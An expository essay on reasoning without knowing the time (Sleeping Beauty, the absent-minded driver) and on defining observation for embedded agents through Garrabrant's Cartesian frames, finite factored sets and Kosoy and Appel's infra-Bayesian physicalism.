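If the coin lands heads with probability β, then when Beauty wakes, the history rule gives heads probability β and the moment rule gives it β/(2 − β). The gap grows if tails leads to more wakings. In one of Halpern's examples, heads has probability 0.99 and tails leads to 9,900 wakings. The history rule still gives heads 0.99. The moment rule gives heads a weight of 0.99 and tails a weight of 0.01 × 9,900 = 99, so Beauty wakes almost certain that the coin landed tails. The rules agree only if every history she considers possible contains the same number of moments she might be in. They always agree for an agent that knows the time, because each history then contains just one such moment.

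### Learning that it is Monday

Elga argues that if Beauty learned it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, so "heads, Monday" and "tails, Monday" should have the same probability. If the coin landed tails, she has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely.

Halpern objects that the probability of heads given that it is Monday may differ from the probability Beauty should assign after learning that it is Monday. He adds two histories, one for heads and one for tails, in which someone tells her on Monday what day it is. Suppose this happens half the time, so each of the four histories has probability 1/4. If someone tells her, one heads history and one tails history remain, and the history rule gives heads probability 1/2. If nobody has told her, and we treat the days within a history as equally likely,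 the same rule gives heads probability 2/3 given that it is Monday.

Halpern also claims that Beauty's overall probability of heads is still 1/2 when nobody has told her the day, but his rule gives 1/3. The tails history in which someone tells her on Monday also contains a Tuesday on which she has forgotten being told, so three histories remain and only one of them has heads. His objection to Elga still holds after this correction, but the history rule's answer now depends on how often someone would have told her the day, even when nobody did.

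### Bets and changes of belief

Repeating the experiment many times doesn't settle the dispute, because the coin lands heads in half the experiments but at only a third of the wakings. Betting doesn't settle it either, as Halpern shows with two schemes that each guarantee a loss of $5. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised the one that exploits a Beauty who answers 1/2. On Sunday she pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on tails, and at each waking she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 on heads. She considers all these bets fair. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and gains $10. If it lands tails, she gains $15 and loses $10 twice.

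Halpern's own scheme exploits a Beauty who, on waking, gives heads a probability of 1/3. On Sunday she pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on heads. At each waking she accepts a bet that costs $20 and returns $30 on tails, but the bookmaker settles it only once per experiment. She loses $5 either way, because on heads she gains $15 and loses $20, and on tails she loses $15 and gains $10. Which answer loses money depends on whether bets count once per waking or once per experiment.

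Halpern finds more support for the history rule in how beliefs change. He states a theorem that an agent that never forgets and uses the history rule updates the probability of any event made of whole histories by conditioning, even if it doesn't know the time. Under the moment rule, Beauty's probability of heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, although she was certain that she would wake. This violates Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which requires an agent's present probability to lie within the range of the probabilities it may have later.

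The theorem does not cover events made of moments, such as "it is Monday". Beauty cannot get her probabilities for these events by conditioning, because none of the moments she considers possible on waking are among those she considers possible on Sunday. A defender of 1/3 can reply that an argument about whole histories does not settle how she should reason about moments.

Halpern attributes the difficulty mainly to asynchrony, meaning that the agent doesn't know what time it is, rather than to forgetting. In another story with the same structure, Beauty forgets nothing but has no sense of time. She waits for one round after heads and two after tails, so she faces the same three moments.

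In an example Halpern takes from the literature, a prisoner with two clocks also forgets nothing. Both clocks run perfectly, but one is an hour ahead of the other, and he thinks each is equally likely to be right. The light goes out at midnight if a fair coin lands heads and stays on if it lands tails. If the clock that is behind is right, then at 11:30 p.m. the other clock reads 12:30. Because the light is still on, the prisoner rules out the history in which the coin landed heads and the clock that is ahead is right. Three equally likely histories remain, so his probability of heads is 1/3. If the clock that is ahead is right, he has ruled out nothing by 11:30 and his probability is still 1/2.

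At the start of the evening, the prisoner can therefore calculate that his average probability of heads at 11:30 will be 5/12, even though it is 1/2 now. The history and moment rules agree here because he never considers two moments of the same history possible at once. Halpern explains that the prisoner has no reason to distrust his later beliefs, since he will not know when it is 11:30.

### The absent-minded driver

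Not knowing the time can also affect what an agent should do. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver planning his way home from a bar. Leaving the highway at the first exit takes him to a disastrous area, with payoff 0. The second exit takes him home, with payoff 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with payoff 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

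A plan that always exits gives 0, and one that always continues gives 1. The driver can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

A history in which the driver passes the first exit contains a moment at each exit, so "I am at the second exit" is true at only one of those moments and does not define a set of histories. His sensors give the same reading at both exits. Piccione and Rubinstein assign probabilities to the exits by counting visits over many trips, which is the moment rule. If the driver plans to pass each exit with probability p = 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of them, so he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + 2/3)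 = 0.6.

Suppose he reconsiders his plan at an exit and assumes that a new value of p would apply there and at any later exit. His expected payoff is 4p − 3p² at the first exit and 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p at the second. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p². This is 1.6 at the planned value of 2/3, but 1.8 at p = 1/3. The driver would therefore like to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit.

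Under this assumption, the only plan he would not want to change is to continue with probability 4/9. Evaluated at the bar, that plan has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two principles. One is to keep to an optimal plan unless new information arrives or preferences change. The other is to always maximise expected payoff given one's present beliefs.

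### Whether the driver contradicts his plan

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what he does there, not what he does at the other exit, although he knows that the same reasoning will apply at both.

The calculation then holds fixed what the driver does at the other exit. Suppose he continues there with probability 2/3. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so his expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues now, he can expect (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 from the first exit and gets 1 from the second, so his expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since both actions have the same expected payoff, he has no reason to change the plan. This is true of no other plan, because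 he would prefer to exit if the planned probability of continuing were higher and to continue if it were lower.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept these assumptions as plausible but not as the only correct ones. Aumann and colleagues had called control over a later exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should not treat a change of mind now as evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also think the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot choose at random. If he plans to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he plans to exit, he must be at the first exit, where he would rather continue. He would therefore want to depart from any plan that doesn't involve randomisation, even if he controls only his present action.

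The reply also depends on the moment rule. If the driver uses the history rule and weights the moments within a history equally, he gives probability 1/3 to the history that ends at the first exit. He divides the other 2/3 equally between the two exits, so his probability of being at the first is 2/3. Exiting then has an expected payoff of 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would abandon the plan even though he controls only his present action.

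Even a driver who keeps to his plan changes some of his probabilities. His probability of reaching the motel is 4/9 at the bar, but at an exit the moment rule raises it to 0.6 × 4/9 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 8/15. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information. Adam Grove and Halpern point out that the value of the trip therefore rises from 4/3 at the bar to 1.6 at an exit. An offer of 4/3 to give up the trip would be fair at the bar, but the driver would refuse it at an exit.

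The driver's beliefs about where he is also depend on his own plan. If he always exits, he can never be at the second exit, but if he always continues, he is equally likely to be at either exit. Piccione and Rubinstein note that Leonard Savage's standard theory of decision requires states that do not depend on the agent's choice. The driver's location doesn't meet this requirement, and neither do complete histories, since his choices determine which history occurs.

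The economist Itzhak Gilboa avoids the difficulty by modelling the driver as two agents, each equally likely to reach an exit first and neither in control of the other. Their game has one equilibrium in which both continue with probability 2/3, and another in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The second equilibrium has an expected payoff of 2, because half the time the agent that continues comes first and the other then takes the exit home. It requires each agent to know which of the two it is, a distinction the original driver lacks. The view from the car is the same in both models, so the sensors cannot settle whether the space should contain only the moments of one driver or also mark which of two agents is acting.

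## Defining observation by the choices an agent has

The absent-minded driver would do best to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, but he cannot follow this rule because he cannot tell the exits apart. Conversely, one can define what an agent can tell apart by the rules it can follow. Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames defines observation this way, without assuming a sensor, a memory or a list of actions.

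### Options, environments and worlds

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options, a set E of environments, and a function that assigns a world a·e to each option a and environment e. A finite frame can be written as a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. In Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), an option is any way the agent can choose to be, so it may be a single movement or a policy for a whole year. The same set of worlds can have many frames. One frame may treat a football team as the agent, while another may treat a single player as the agent and the rest of the team as part of the environment.

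Decision theorists usually take a set of acts as given and ask which is best. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) study the acts themselves in *Cartesian Frames*. They treat two acts as the same if they lead to the same world in every environment.

In Garrabrant's main example, the environment is either rainy or dry and the agent may carry an umbrella. The agent has four options.

| Option | Rain | Dry |
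|---|---|---|
| take | rain, umbrella | dry, umbrella |
| leave | rain, no umbrella | dry, no umbrella |
| take if rain | rain, umbrella | dry, no umbrella |
| take if dry | rain, no umbrella | dry, umbrella |

A set S of worlds is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option a that matches a₀ when the world is in S and a₁ when it is not. Formally, for every environment e, a·e = a₀·e if a·e is in S, and a·e = a₁·e otherwise. Rain is observable here because every such mixture of two rows is also a row. For instance, mixing "take" in the rain with "leave" in dry weather gives the row "take if rain".

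Without the option "take if rain", that mixture is missing and rain is no longer observable. Removing "take if dry" has the same effect, as does removing "take", which is the mixture of "take if rain" in the rain and "take if dry" in dry weather. The definition doesn't distinguish simple options from conditional ones.

Giving an agent more options can also make a fact unobservable. Suppose an agent's only options are "take" and "take if rain", so it always has its umbrella in the rain and can choose whether to have it in dry weather. Rain is observable for this agent because following one option in the rain and the other in dry weather always gives the same result as one of the two. If the agent gains the option "leave", rain stops being observable, because the agent would also need "take if dry" to combine "leave" in the rain with "take" in dry weather. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory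 in the Alignment Newsletter, calls the criterion black-or-white, since one missing combination is enough to fail it.

### Why observables obey the rules of logic

If S is observable, so is its complement, because the agent can swap the roles of a₀ and a₁. The union of two observable sets S and T is also observable, because the agent can mix twice.

1. Choose an option a₂ that matches a₀ when S holds and a₁ otherwise.
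2. Choose an option a₃ that matches a₀ when T holds and a₂ otherwise.

When T holds, a₃ matches a₀. When T fails, a₃ matches a₂, which matches a₀ if S holds and a₁ if it does not. So a₃ matches a₀ if at least one of S and T holds, and a₁ if neither does. Intersections follow from complements and unions, so if there are finitely many worlds, the observable sets form a σ-algebra.

Garrabrant also defines control. An agent can control S if it has one option that puts the world in S whatever the environment, and another that keeps the world out of S whatever the environment. With all four options, the agent can control whether it has the umbrella and whether its umbrella matches the weather.

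No agent can both observe and control the same set S unless the frame has no environments. Garrabrant (2020) derives this in the slides *Cartesian Frames* from a lemma that each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside an observable set. Suppose S is observable but, for some environment e, a₀·e is in S and a₁·e is not. The agent would then need an option a that matches a₁ when S holds and a₀ when it does not. If a·e were in S, it would equal a₁·e, which is not in S. If a·e were outside S, it would equal a₀·e, which is in S. No option can do this, so the lemma holds. If the agent could also control S, every column would contain a world inside S and a world outside it, which contradicts the lemma.

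The lemma's condition is necessary for observation but not sufficient. An agent with only "take" and "leave" has no influence on the weather but cannot observe it either.

This definition gives odd results for frames with few options. An agent with only one option can observe every set of worlds, because the only mixture it needs is that option itself. A stone therefore observes everything, whereas under Ay and Löhr's intrinsic σ-algebra, an agent without a sensor can distinguish nothing. Garrabrant acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, but argues that if choices are basic, the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on.

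A similar oddity arises with a third environment, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so all four options lead to the same world. The agent can no longer control anything, because it cannot prevent the meteor. But "the meteor strikes" is observable, even though that world has no agent to observe it.

### Splitting the agent in two

Garrabrant gives eight equivalent definitions of observability, some of which correspond to different ideas of what observing is. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) shows that if an agent can observe S, one can split the agent into two. The first agent decides what to do in the worlds in S, and its environment guarantees that S holds. The second does the same for the worlds outside S. Pairing each option of the first agent with each option of the second gives back the original agent. In the umbrella example, each of the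 two agents has two options, "take" and "leave", so there are 2 × 2 = 4 pairs.

Another definition splits the agent into a team of two members who both exist in every world. One member's choice has an effect only if it rains, and the other's only if it is dry. The two together are again the original agent. Garrabrant associates the previous definition with "updateful" observation and this one with "updateless" observation. An updateful agent discards the worlds its observation rules out, while an updateless agent still considers them and relies only on its choice making no difference there.

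A third definition moves control of a feature of the world between the agent and the environment. "Externalising" the feature gives control of it to the environment and lets the agent choose a response to each of its possible values. "Internalising" the feature gives control of it to the agent. The feature is observable exactly when internalising it and then externalising it returns the original frame.

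Externalising also makes it possible to describe an agent that learns over time. In a frame for a whole game of chess, the player's choices include her first move. That move cannot depend on her opponent's first move, so his move is not observable. Shah explains that once her first move is externalised, her opponent's first move becomes observable for the rest of her choices. As the game goes on, the player can control less and observe more.

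Bob is in a dark room with a door that is either red or blue. He first decides whether to press the light switch, and then whether to open the door. If he leaves the switch alone, he can open the door or keep it shut. If he presses it, he can follow any of four rules for whether to open the door given its colour. He has six options in total, but none of them is to press the switch only if the door is red. Under this definition, the colour is therefore not observable, even though he can see it by turning on the light.

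Externalising the switch gives him one option for each combination of a plan for the dark and a plan for the light, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 options. The observable sets are now the unions of the three cells that his eyesight generated, which are "the light is on and the door is red", "the light is on and the door is blue" and "the light is off".

Externalising a decision also handles observations that destroy evidence. In the world with two hidden bits, suppose the agent looks at one bit and then answers "yes" or "no" based on what it saw. Each possible world specifies the starting bits, where the agent looked and what it answered. Externalising the decision about where to look makes four sets and their unions observable. One of the four is "the agent looked at x, and x was 1". The set "both bits were 1" is not observable, although it belongs to the intrinsic σ-algebra.

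### Comparison with a sensor's distinctions

The two approaches agree exactly in one important case. Suppose a sensor responds to the environment, the agent may choose any rule from readings to at least two acts, and each world records both the environment and the act. If two environments give the same reading, every rule gives the same act in both, so no observable set can separate them. If a set consists of all the environments that give any of certain readings, the agent can follow one rule on those readings and another on the rest, so the set is observable. The observable sets therefore correspond one-to-one with the sensor's distinctions.

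Defining observation by an agent's choices differs from defining it by the sensor's σ-algebra when the agent cannot choose every rule. An agent that receives an encrypted bit without the secret primes has no practical way to follow the rule "light the lamp if the bit is 1". If its options include only rules it can follow, the bit is not observable, although it belongs to the sensor's σ-algebra. The choice-based definition therefore allows for limits on computation that the σ-algebra leaves out. But a modeller still has to decide whether running the correct program counts as an option for an agent that doesn't know which program is correct.

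The proof about unions covers only finitely many sets, so in an infinite world a countable union of observable sets may not be observable. Suppose a counter may show any whole number, and an agent's permitted rules are those that say "take" for all but finitely many numbers or "leave" for all but finitely many. For each number n, "the counter shows n" is observable, because changing a permitted rule at one number gives another permitted rule. "The counter shows an even number" is a countable union of these sets, but it is not observable, because the rule "take if even, leave if odd" gives each answer infinitely often and so is not permitted. The observable sets are those that contain finitely many numbers or all but finitely many, and they do not form a σ-algebra.

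If the agent may instead choose any measurable rule from readings to acts, the observable sets form the whole σ-algebra generated by the sensor, even with infinitely many readings. Closure under countable unions then comes from allowing all measurable rules rather than from the definition of observing. A general extension of observables to infinite partitions and σ-algebras remains unfinished.

### When looking leaves a trace

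What an agent can observe also depends on how finely one describes the worlds. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a coarse description records what Amy has for lunch, and a finer one also records the colour of her socks. A function p from fine worlds to coarse ones turns any frame over the fine worlds into a frame over the coarse ones by replacing the world in each cell of the table with its coarse version.

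Anything observable in the fine frame is also observable in the coarse one, provided that the coarse description can still express it. If two fine worlds are the same, so are their coarse versions, so the same mixtures still work. The converse fails. Suppose the agent has four options: take the umbrella without looking, leave it without looking, go to the window and take it only if it is raining, or go to the window and take it only if it is dry. If the worlds record whether the agent went to the window, rain is not observable. Mixing "take without looking" in the rain with "leave without looking" in dry weather would require an option that depends on the weather without a visit to the window, and no option does this. Deleting the visit from the description gives the original four-row table, in which rain is observable.

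An agent that always looks out of the window would avoid this particular problem, since looking would be part of every option. But "take" and "take if rain" are still different rules, and the agent's brain or memory must differ depending on which one it follows. A full physical description would record that difference even when it rains and both rules lead the agent to take the umbrella.

If every world records which option the agent chose, so that different options never lead to the same world, an agent with at least two options can observe only what is certain or impossible in its frame. To see why, suppose that S is observable, and take two different options a₀ and a₁. Their mixture leads to a world that a₀ or a₁ also leads to, so it must be one of the two. If it is a₀, it never leads to the same world as a₁, so S must hold in every environment under a₀. By the lemma about columns, S then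 contains every world in the table. If the mixture is a₁, S contains none of them.

When observation is defined by an agent's choices, a finer description of the world can remove some of the agent's observables, even if nothing ever fails. Sensor-generated σ-algebras do not have this problem. "It is raining" remains a distinction when the world states include the agent's memory, as long as the sensor's reading still determines whether it is raining. The lamp's sensor lost a distinction only because it could fail.

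Leaving the agent's thinking out of the description avoids this result, but this is reasonable only if the thinking has no other effects that matter. For Soares's heat-sensitive prize box, a description that includes the prizes but ignores the heat from the agent's computing would give the wrong world for some options. So the definition of observing has to include the level of description, along with the agent and the fact it observes.

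### Observation in a finite factored set

Garrabrant's next framework, presented in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), makes that level explicit. A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions, called factors, each with at least two classes, such that choosing one class from each factor always leaves exactly one element of the set. For example, arranging four elements in a table with two rows and two columns gives a factorization whose factors are "which row" and "which column". Three different factorizations of the four elements arise this way. The fourth has a single factor, the partition that puts each element in its own class.

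The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which class of the partition an element is in. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One partition comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Garrabrant thinks this captures a meaningful notion of time and that Cartesian frames mostly fail to do so.

The umbrella example has three factors with two classes each: the weather, what the agent does if it rains, and what it does if it is dry. Together they give 2³ = 8 elements, each of which also specifies what the agent would have done in the other weather. The agent's choice, A, combines the last two factors. W, which represents what the agent cares about in the world, includes only the weather and whether the agent has an umbrella.

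In this framework, an agent observes an event with respect to W if two conditions hold.

1. Its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens.
2. If the event does not happen, its choice is orthogonal to W.

Garrabrant interprets this as meaning that the agent can "safely assume" that the event holds. For an agent to observe a partition, such as rain or dry, its whole choice must be orthogonal to the partition and must be divisible into parts that each observe one class. In the umbrella example, the agent observes the weather because its plan for rain makes no difference in dry weather and its plan for dry weather makes none in rain. If W also recorded the agent's whole plan, the plan for rain would affect W even in dry weather, and the division would fail, as it did for fully described worlds.

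Under the two conditions, an agent can see something without observing it in some cases involving predictors. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a predictor fills a see-through box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. An agent looking at the full box can tell from its sensors what is in it. But the agent's choice affects whether the box is full, so the first condition fails and the agent does not observe the contents in Garrabrant's sense.

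In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for a payment if it lands tails. On heads, it gives the agent a larger sum if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent's choice on tails doesn't affect the coin, but it affects what the agent receives on heads. The second condition therefore fails, so under this definition an agent that sees tails does not observe tails.

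Such loops can arise without a perfect predictor. The AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces the subject with a chess player whose guess about her opponent's reply influences her move, which in turn influences the reply. Garrabrant suggests treating her model of the outcome as a coarser version of the outcome. The coarse version can come before her decision and the full outcome after it, so they need not form a loop.

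He presents these applications as speculative and expects some may be dead ends. He also allows that orthogonality may sometimes be only an agent's simplifying assumption. For example, an agent that sees a coin land heads may assume that its choice has no effect in the tails worlds, even if this is only approximately true.

The theory requires finite sets because the definition of a history can fail in infinite ones. For example, suppose the factors are the tosses in an infinite sequence of coin tosses, and a partition separates the sequences with finitely many heads from the rest. One can ignore any finite number of tosses and still determine the answer from the others, so no toss belongs to every set of factors that determines it. If the history is defined as what all those sets share, it is empty, and the partition is orthogonal to itself even though it has two classes. Garrabrant lists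 several possible repairs without choosing one.

### Factored space models

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in terms of random variables on a product of finite sets and shows how to build such a product from a causal graph. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values its causes may take, and that factor gives the value the variable would have in that case. A graph with an arrow from the weather to the umbrella produces the three factors in the umbrella example.

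The main advantage of factored spaces over causal graphs is that a detailed variable and a coarse one can belong to the same model. Let X be the energies of all the particles in a gas, Y their average, and Z the reading of a thermometer that adds independent noise to Y. X gives no further information about Z once Y is known, and neither does Y once X is known, because X determines Y. The usual rule for reading independence from a graph would then imply that Z is independent of X and Y together, which is false. So no causal graph of these variables captures exactly the right independences, but a factored space can. This matters for observation because the coarse world an agent cares about is a function of a more detailed one.

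Garrabrant and colleagues call two variables structurally independent if their histories share no factor. This is stricter than statistical independence. For example, whether two fair coins match is statistically independent of the first coin's result, but not if the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent, and that the same holds conditional on a third variable. Garrabrant's definition of observing therefore requires more than an accidental lack of correlation between an agent's choice and the weather.

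The 2024 paper uses the sensor-based notion of observation rather than extending that definition. It calls a variable "observed" if the variable is a function of a given variable O, which represents the available data, or equivalently, by the Doob–Dynkin lemma, if it is measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by O. Here O plays the role of the sensor, and the definition does not refer to anyone's choices.

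### Where the options come from

Shah points out that Cartesian frames do not apply directly to deterministic physical laws, because the frames start from an agent that chooses freely among options. He describes them as a model of agency "from the inside" and warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents in a neural network. His example treats the atmosphere as an agent that "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the environment determines whether the ice sheets melt. He chose this example because the atmosphere fits the definition as well as a person with an umbrella does, even though it should not count as an agent.

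Garrabrant largely accepts this limit. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes free choice as its most fundamental concept and aims to describe what an agent could do rather than what it does. Garrabrant regards the boundary between agent and environment as a frame that someone imposes on a world with no such boundary, and as an approximation with known limits. One can compare many frames over the same worlds, so conclusions need not depend on one choice of boundary. This improves on a Cartesian model with fixed channels, but it does not identify which frames describe real agents, and looking for agents in a system's dynamics is a separate problem.

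The choice of frame can change what an agent observes. Suppose a deterministic robot has a rain sensor and a program that makes it take an umbrella when it rains. In a frame where the program is fixed, the robot has only one option, and every set of worlds is observable. In a frame where the program could have been different, the robot has the four options in the umbrella table and observes rain. In a frame where the command that reaches its arm varies instead, its only options are "take" and "leave", and it observes nothing about the weather, although its sensor works equally well in all three frames.

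## World-models that include the agent's own computation

A Cartesian frame starts with an agent's options and doesn't specify which physical process chooses among them. Two other theories, unlike AIXI, include that process in the agent's hypotheses. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes the physical world together with the outputs of programs, and one can derive from it where the agent's own program runs. In Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, a hypothesis predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

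### Sets of distributions

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) represents uncertainty with sets of probability distributions instead of a single prior. Suppose an agent has to guess how a coin will land, loses 1 if it guesses wrong, and knows only that the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. With a single prior that gives heads probability ½, every way of guessing has the same expected loss. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole set of distributions and judges each option by its highest expected loss. This is 0.7 for guessing heads and for guessing tails. If the agent flips its own fair coin to choose a guess, its expected loss is 0.5 whatever the true probability is, so it prefers to randomise.

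Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty. Its extreme case, total uncertainty, is the set of all distributions over the possible outcomes. Kosoy argues that an embedded agent needs such sets because it cannot have a full description of a world larger than itself.

The sets also contain incomplete distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than one. If a set contains a distribution, it also contains every distribution that results from lowering some of its probabilities.

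### Which programs the universe runs

A physicalist hypothesis consists of a finite set of physical states and a set of distributions over pairs. Each pair contains a physical state and a list of outputs, one for every program under consideration. The outputs are mathematical facts, but the agent may not have calculated them.

Suppose there is one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and the physical world is a single lamp. The agent is totally uncertain about the output, and its hypothesis gives the probability that the lamp is lit for each output. The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair of output and lamp state, the set of outputs consistent with the physical facts. The universe runs the program if this set contains only the actual output, and does not if it contains both outputs. The set is like a cell of a partition, but it contains the program outputs consistent with the physical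 facts rather than the world states consistent with an agent's reading.

The transform consists of every distribution over these triples that passes the following test.

1. Check that the set in each triple contains the actual output.
2. Choose any rule for changing outputs, such as "replace every output with 0", and apply it without changing the sets or the lamp.
3. Delete the triples whose new output is no longer in their set.
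4. Ignore the sets and check that the hypothesis allows the complete or incomplete distribution that remains.

A distribution has to pass for every possible rule. Suppose the hypothesis is that the lamp is lit exactly when the output is 1, and consider the claim that the output is 1, the lamp is lit and the program does not run. The set then contains both outputs, so changing the output to 0 deletes nothing. This leaves a lit lamp with output 0, which the hypothesis forbids, so the claim fails. If the set contains only 1, the same change deletes the triple, and nothing is left to conflict with the hypothesis. The universe must therefore run the program.

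| Chance of a lit lamp if the output is 0 | Chance of a lit lamp if the output is 1 | Greatest probability that the program does not run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the middle row, the lamp is lit with probability at least 0.2 and dark with probability at least 0.1, whichever output is correct. This overlap, 0.3 in total, is the part of the lamp's behaviour that doesn't depend on the program. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two outputs, the overlap is always the greatest probability that the program does not run. A cover in Zhang and Shell's sense would not show the lamp's dependence on the program, because both lamp states are possible with both outputs.

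### Why a single prior fails

Suppose the lamp is always dark, so nothing in the world depends on the program, but the agent has an ordinary prior that assigns probability p to output 1. Let u be the probability that the program does not run, r₁ the probability that it runs and outputs 1, and r₀ the probability that it runs and outputs 0.

Replacing every output with 1 keeps the triples counted in u and r₁ and deletes the rest. Under the prior, output 1 has a probability of at most p, so u + r₁ ≤ p. Likewise, replacing every output with 0 gives u + r₀ ≤ 1 − p. Adding the two inequalities gives 2u + r₁ + r₀ ≤ 1. In a complete distribution u + r₁ + r₀ = 1, so u must be zero, and the program counts as running although it has no effect. Only an incomplete distribution can have u above zero. With total uncertainty about the output, both limits rise to 1 and u can be anything from 0 to 1.

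Even with sets of distributions, any mathematical fact included in a hypothesis counts as physically present in every state of that hypothesis. Which programs run therefore seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the universe, so the universe contains that fact. Their reply applies only to facts that some agent has learned, and they leave open whether different agents would always agree about which programs run.

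Uncertainty about the physics can also keep an agent from inferring that a program runs. Suppose the lamp shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another, like the light sensor with crossed wires. Either hypothesis alone implies that the program runs. If the agent mixes them equally on the same two lamp states, the lamp may be lit half the time whatever the output is, and the mixture no longer implies that the program runs. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and then mix the results, which is equivalent to including the wiring in the physical state.

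### Observations as runs of a program

This theory represents the agent as a program, G, that takes a history of actions and observations as input and outputs the next action. A history occurs if the universe runs G on it. The agent therefore doesn't need a bridge hypothesis that specifies its sensors.

In the example of the lamp whose sensor may be broken, suppose G receives a reading of 0 or 1 and decides whether a robot raises its arm, and the agent is totally uncertain what G will decide. According to the agent's physical hypothesis, the arm follows G(1) when the lamp is on and the sensor works, and G(0) in the other three states. By the bridge transform, the universe runs G(1) in the first state and G(0) in the other three. The sensor generates the same partition, but here it follows from how the arm depends on G. If an anvil has crushed the robot and the arm no longer depends on G,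 the universe need not run G on either input.

The method finds only runs that leave a trace in the physical state. If the hypothesis describes the lamp but not the arm or the robot's memory, G need not run anywhere. Ay and Löhr's passive observer can distinguish states without influencing the world, but the method can locate such an observer only if the physicalist hypothesis describes the observer's hardware.

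If one copy of the agent is in a red room and another is in a green room, the universe runs G on both inputs. The hypothesis doesn't mark one copy as the agent, so it gives no probability of being in the red room. Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent may need an additional theory to predict which copy's experience will be its own.

The agent compares policies by supposing that G follows each one, but only on histories that really occur. A history occurs only if the universe also ran G on every earlier part of it and G chose the actions the history records. Without this restriction, the agent would be responsible for copies that someone had given false memories, and it could not learn by trusting its memory. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative because they have not yet proved that agents using it learn well.

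If a hypothesis includes no copy of the agent, every policy has the same result under it, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The same is usually true if the universe runs G on every history, whatever G does. The agent's choice therefore depends more on hypotheses that explain why it exists and what it observes. AIXI, by contrast, treats its own existence as given.

Kosoy and Appel expect physicalist agents to have a further advantage when something simple happens to the percepts. If a towel covers AIXI's camera, every pixel turns black. "All pixels are black" is a short description, so programs in which the world behaves quite differently from then on are only slightly longer than the correct one. A physicalist agent's equivalent hypothesis would be a physical law that changes when a towel covers one particular camera, which would take far longer to state. But Kosoy and Appel have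 not proved that physicalist agents learn faster, and their results so far cover only finite sets and a finite number of steps.

The theory also allows goals that do not refer to percepts. For example, an agent might want there to be many gliders, which are moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life. It can treat a history of the game as real if the universe runs the programs that calculate that history. This goal keeps its meaning when the agent changes its physical theory, because it refers to programs rather than physical states, so the agent does not need the kind of translation that de Blanc proposed. However, Kosoy and Appel do not yet know how to handle goals defined by a random physical theory.

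### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can imply that a program runs, but never that it does not. If a distribution in which the program does not run passes the test, it still passes when changed so that the program runs. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a finer description might reveal a computation that a coarse one missed, such as one among the atoms of an object the agent had treated as solid.

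This restricts what an agent can want if it judges options by their highest expected loss. Suppose an agent loses 1 if a certain program runs and 0 if it does not, and it can choose whether to build a machine that runs the program. The transform includes distributions in which the program runs even if the machine is not built, so the highest expected loss is 1 in both cases and the agent has no reason to prefer either option.

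Under the monotonicity principle, the universe running more programs can never increase the agent's loss. An agent that cares only about its own experience in a red room and a green room must rank having neither experience as worst and having both as best, with ties allowed. Death is then the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, and additional copies of itself can never make things worse. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about.

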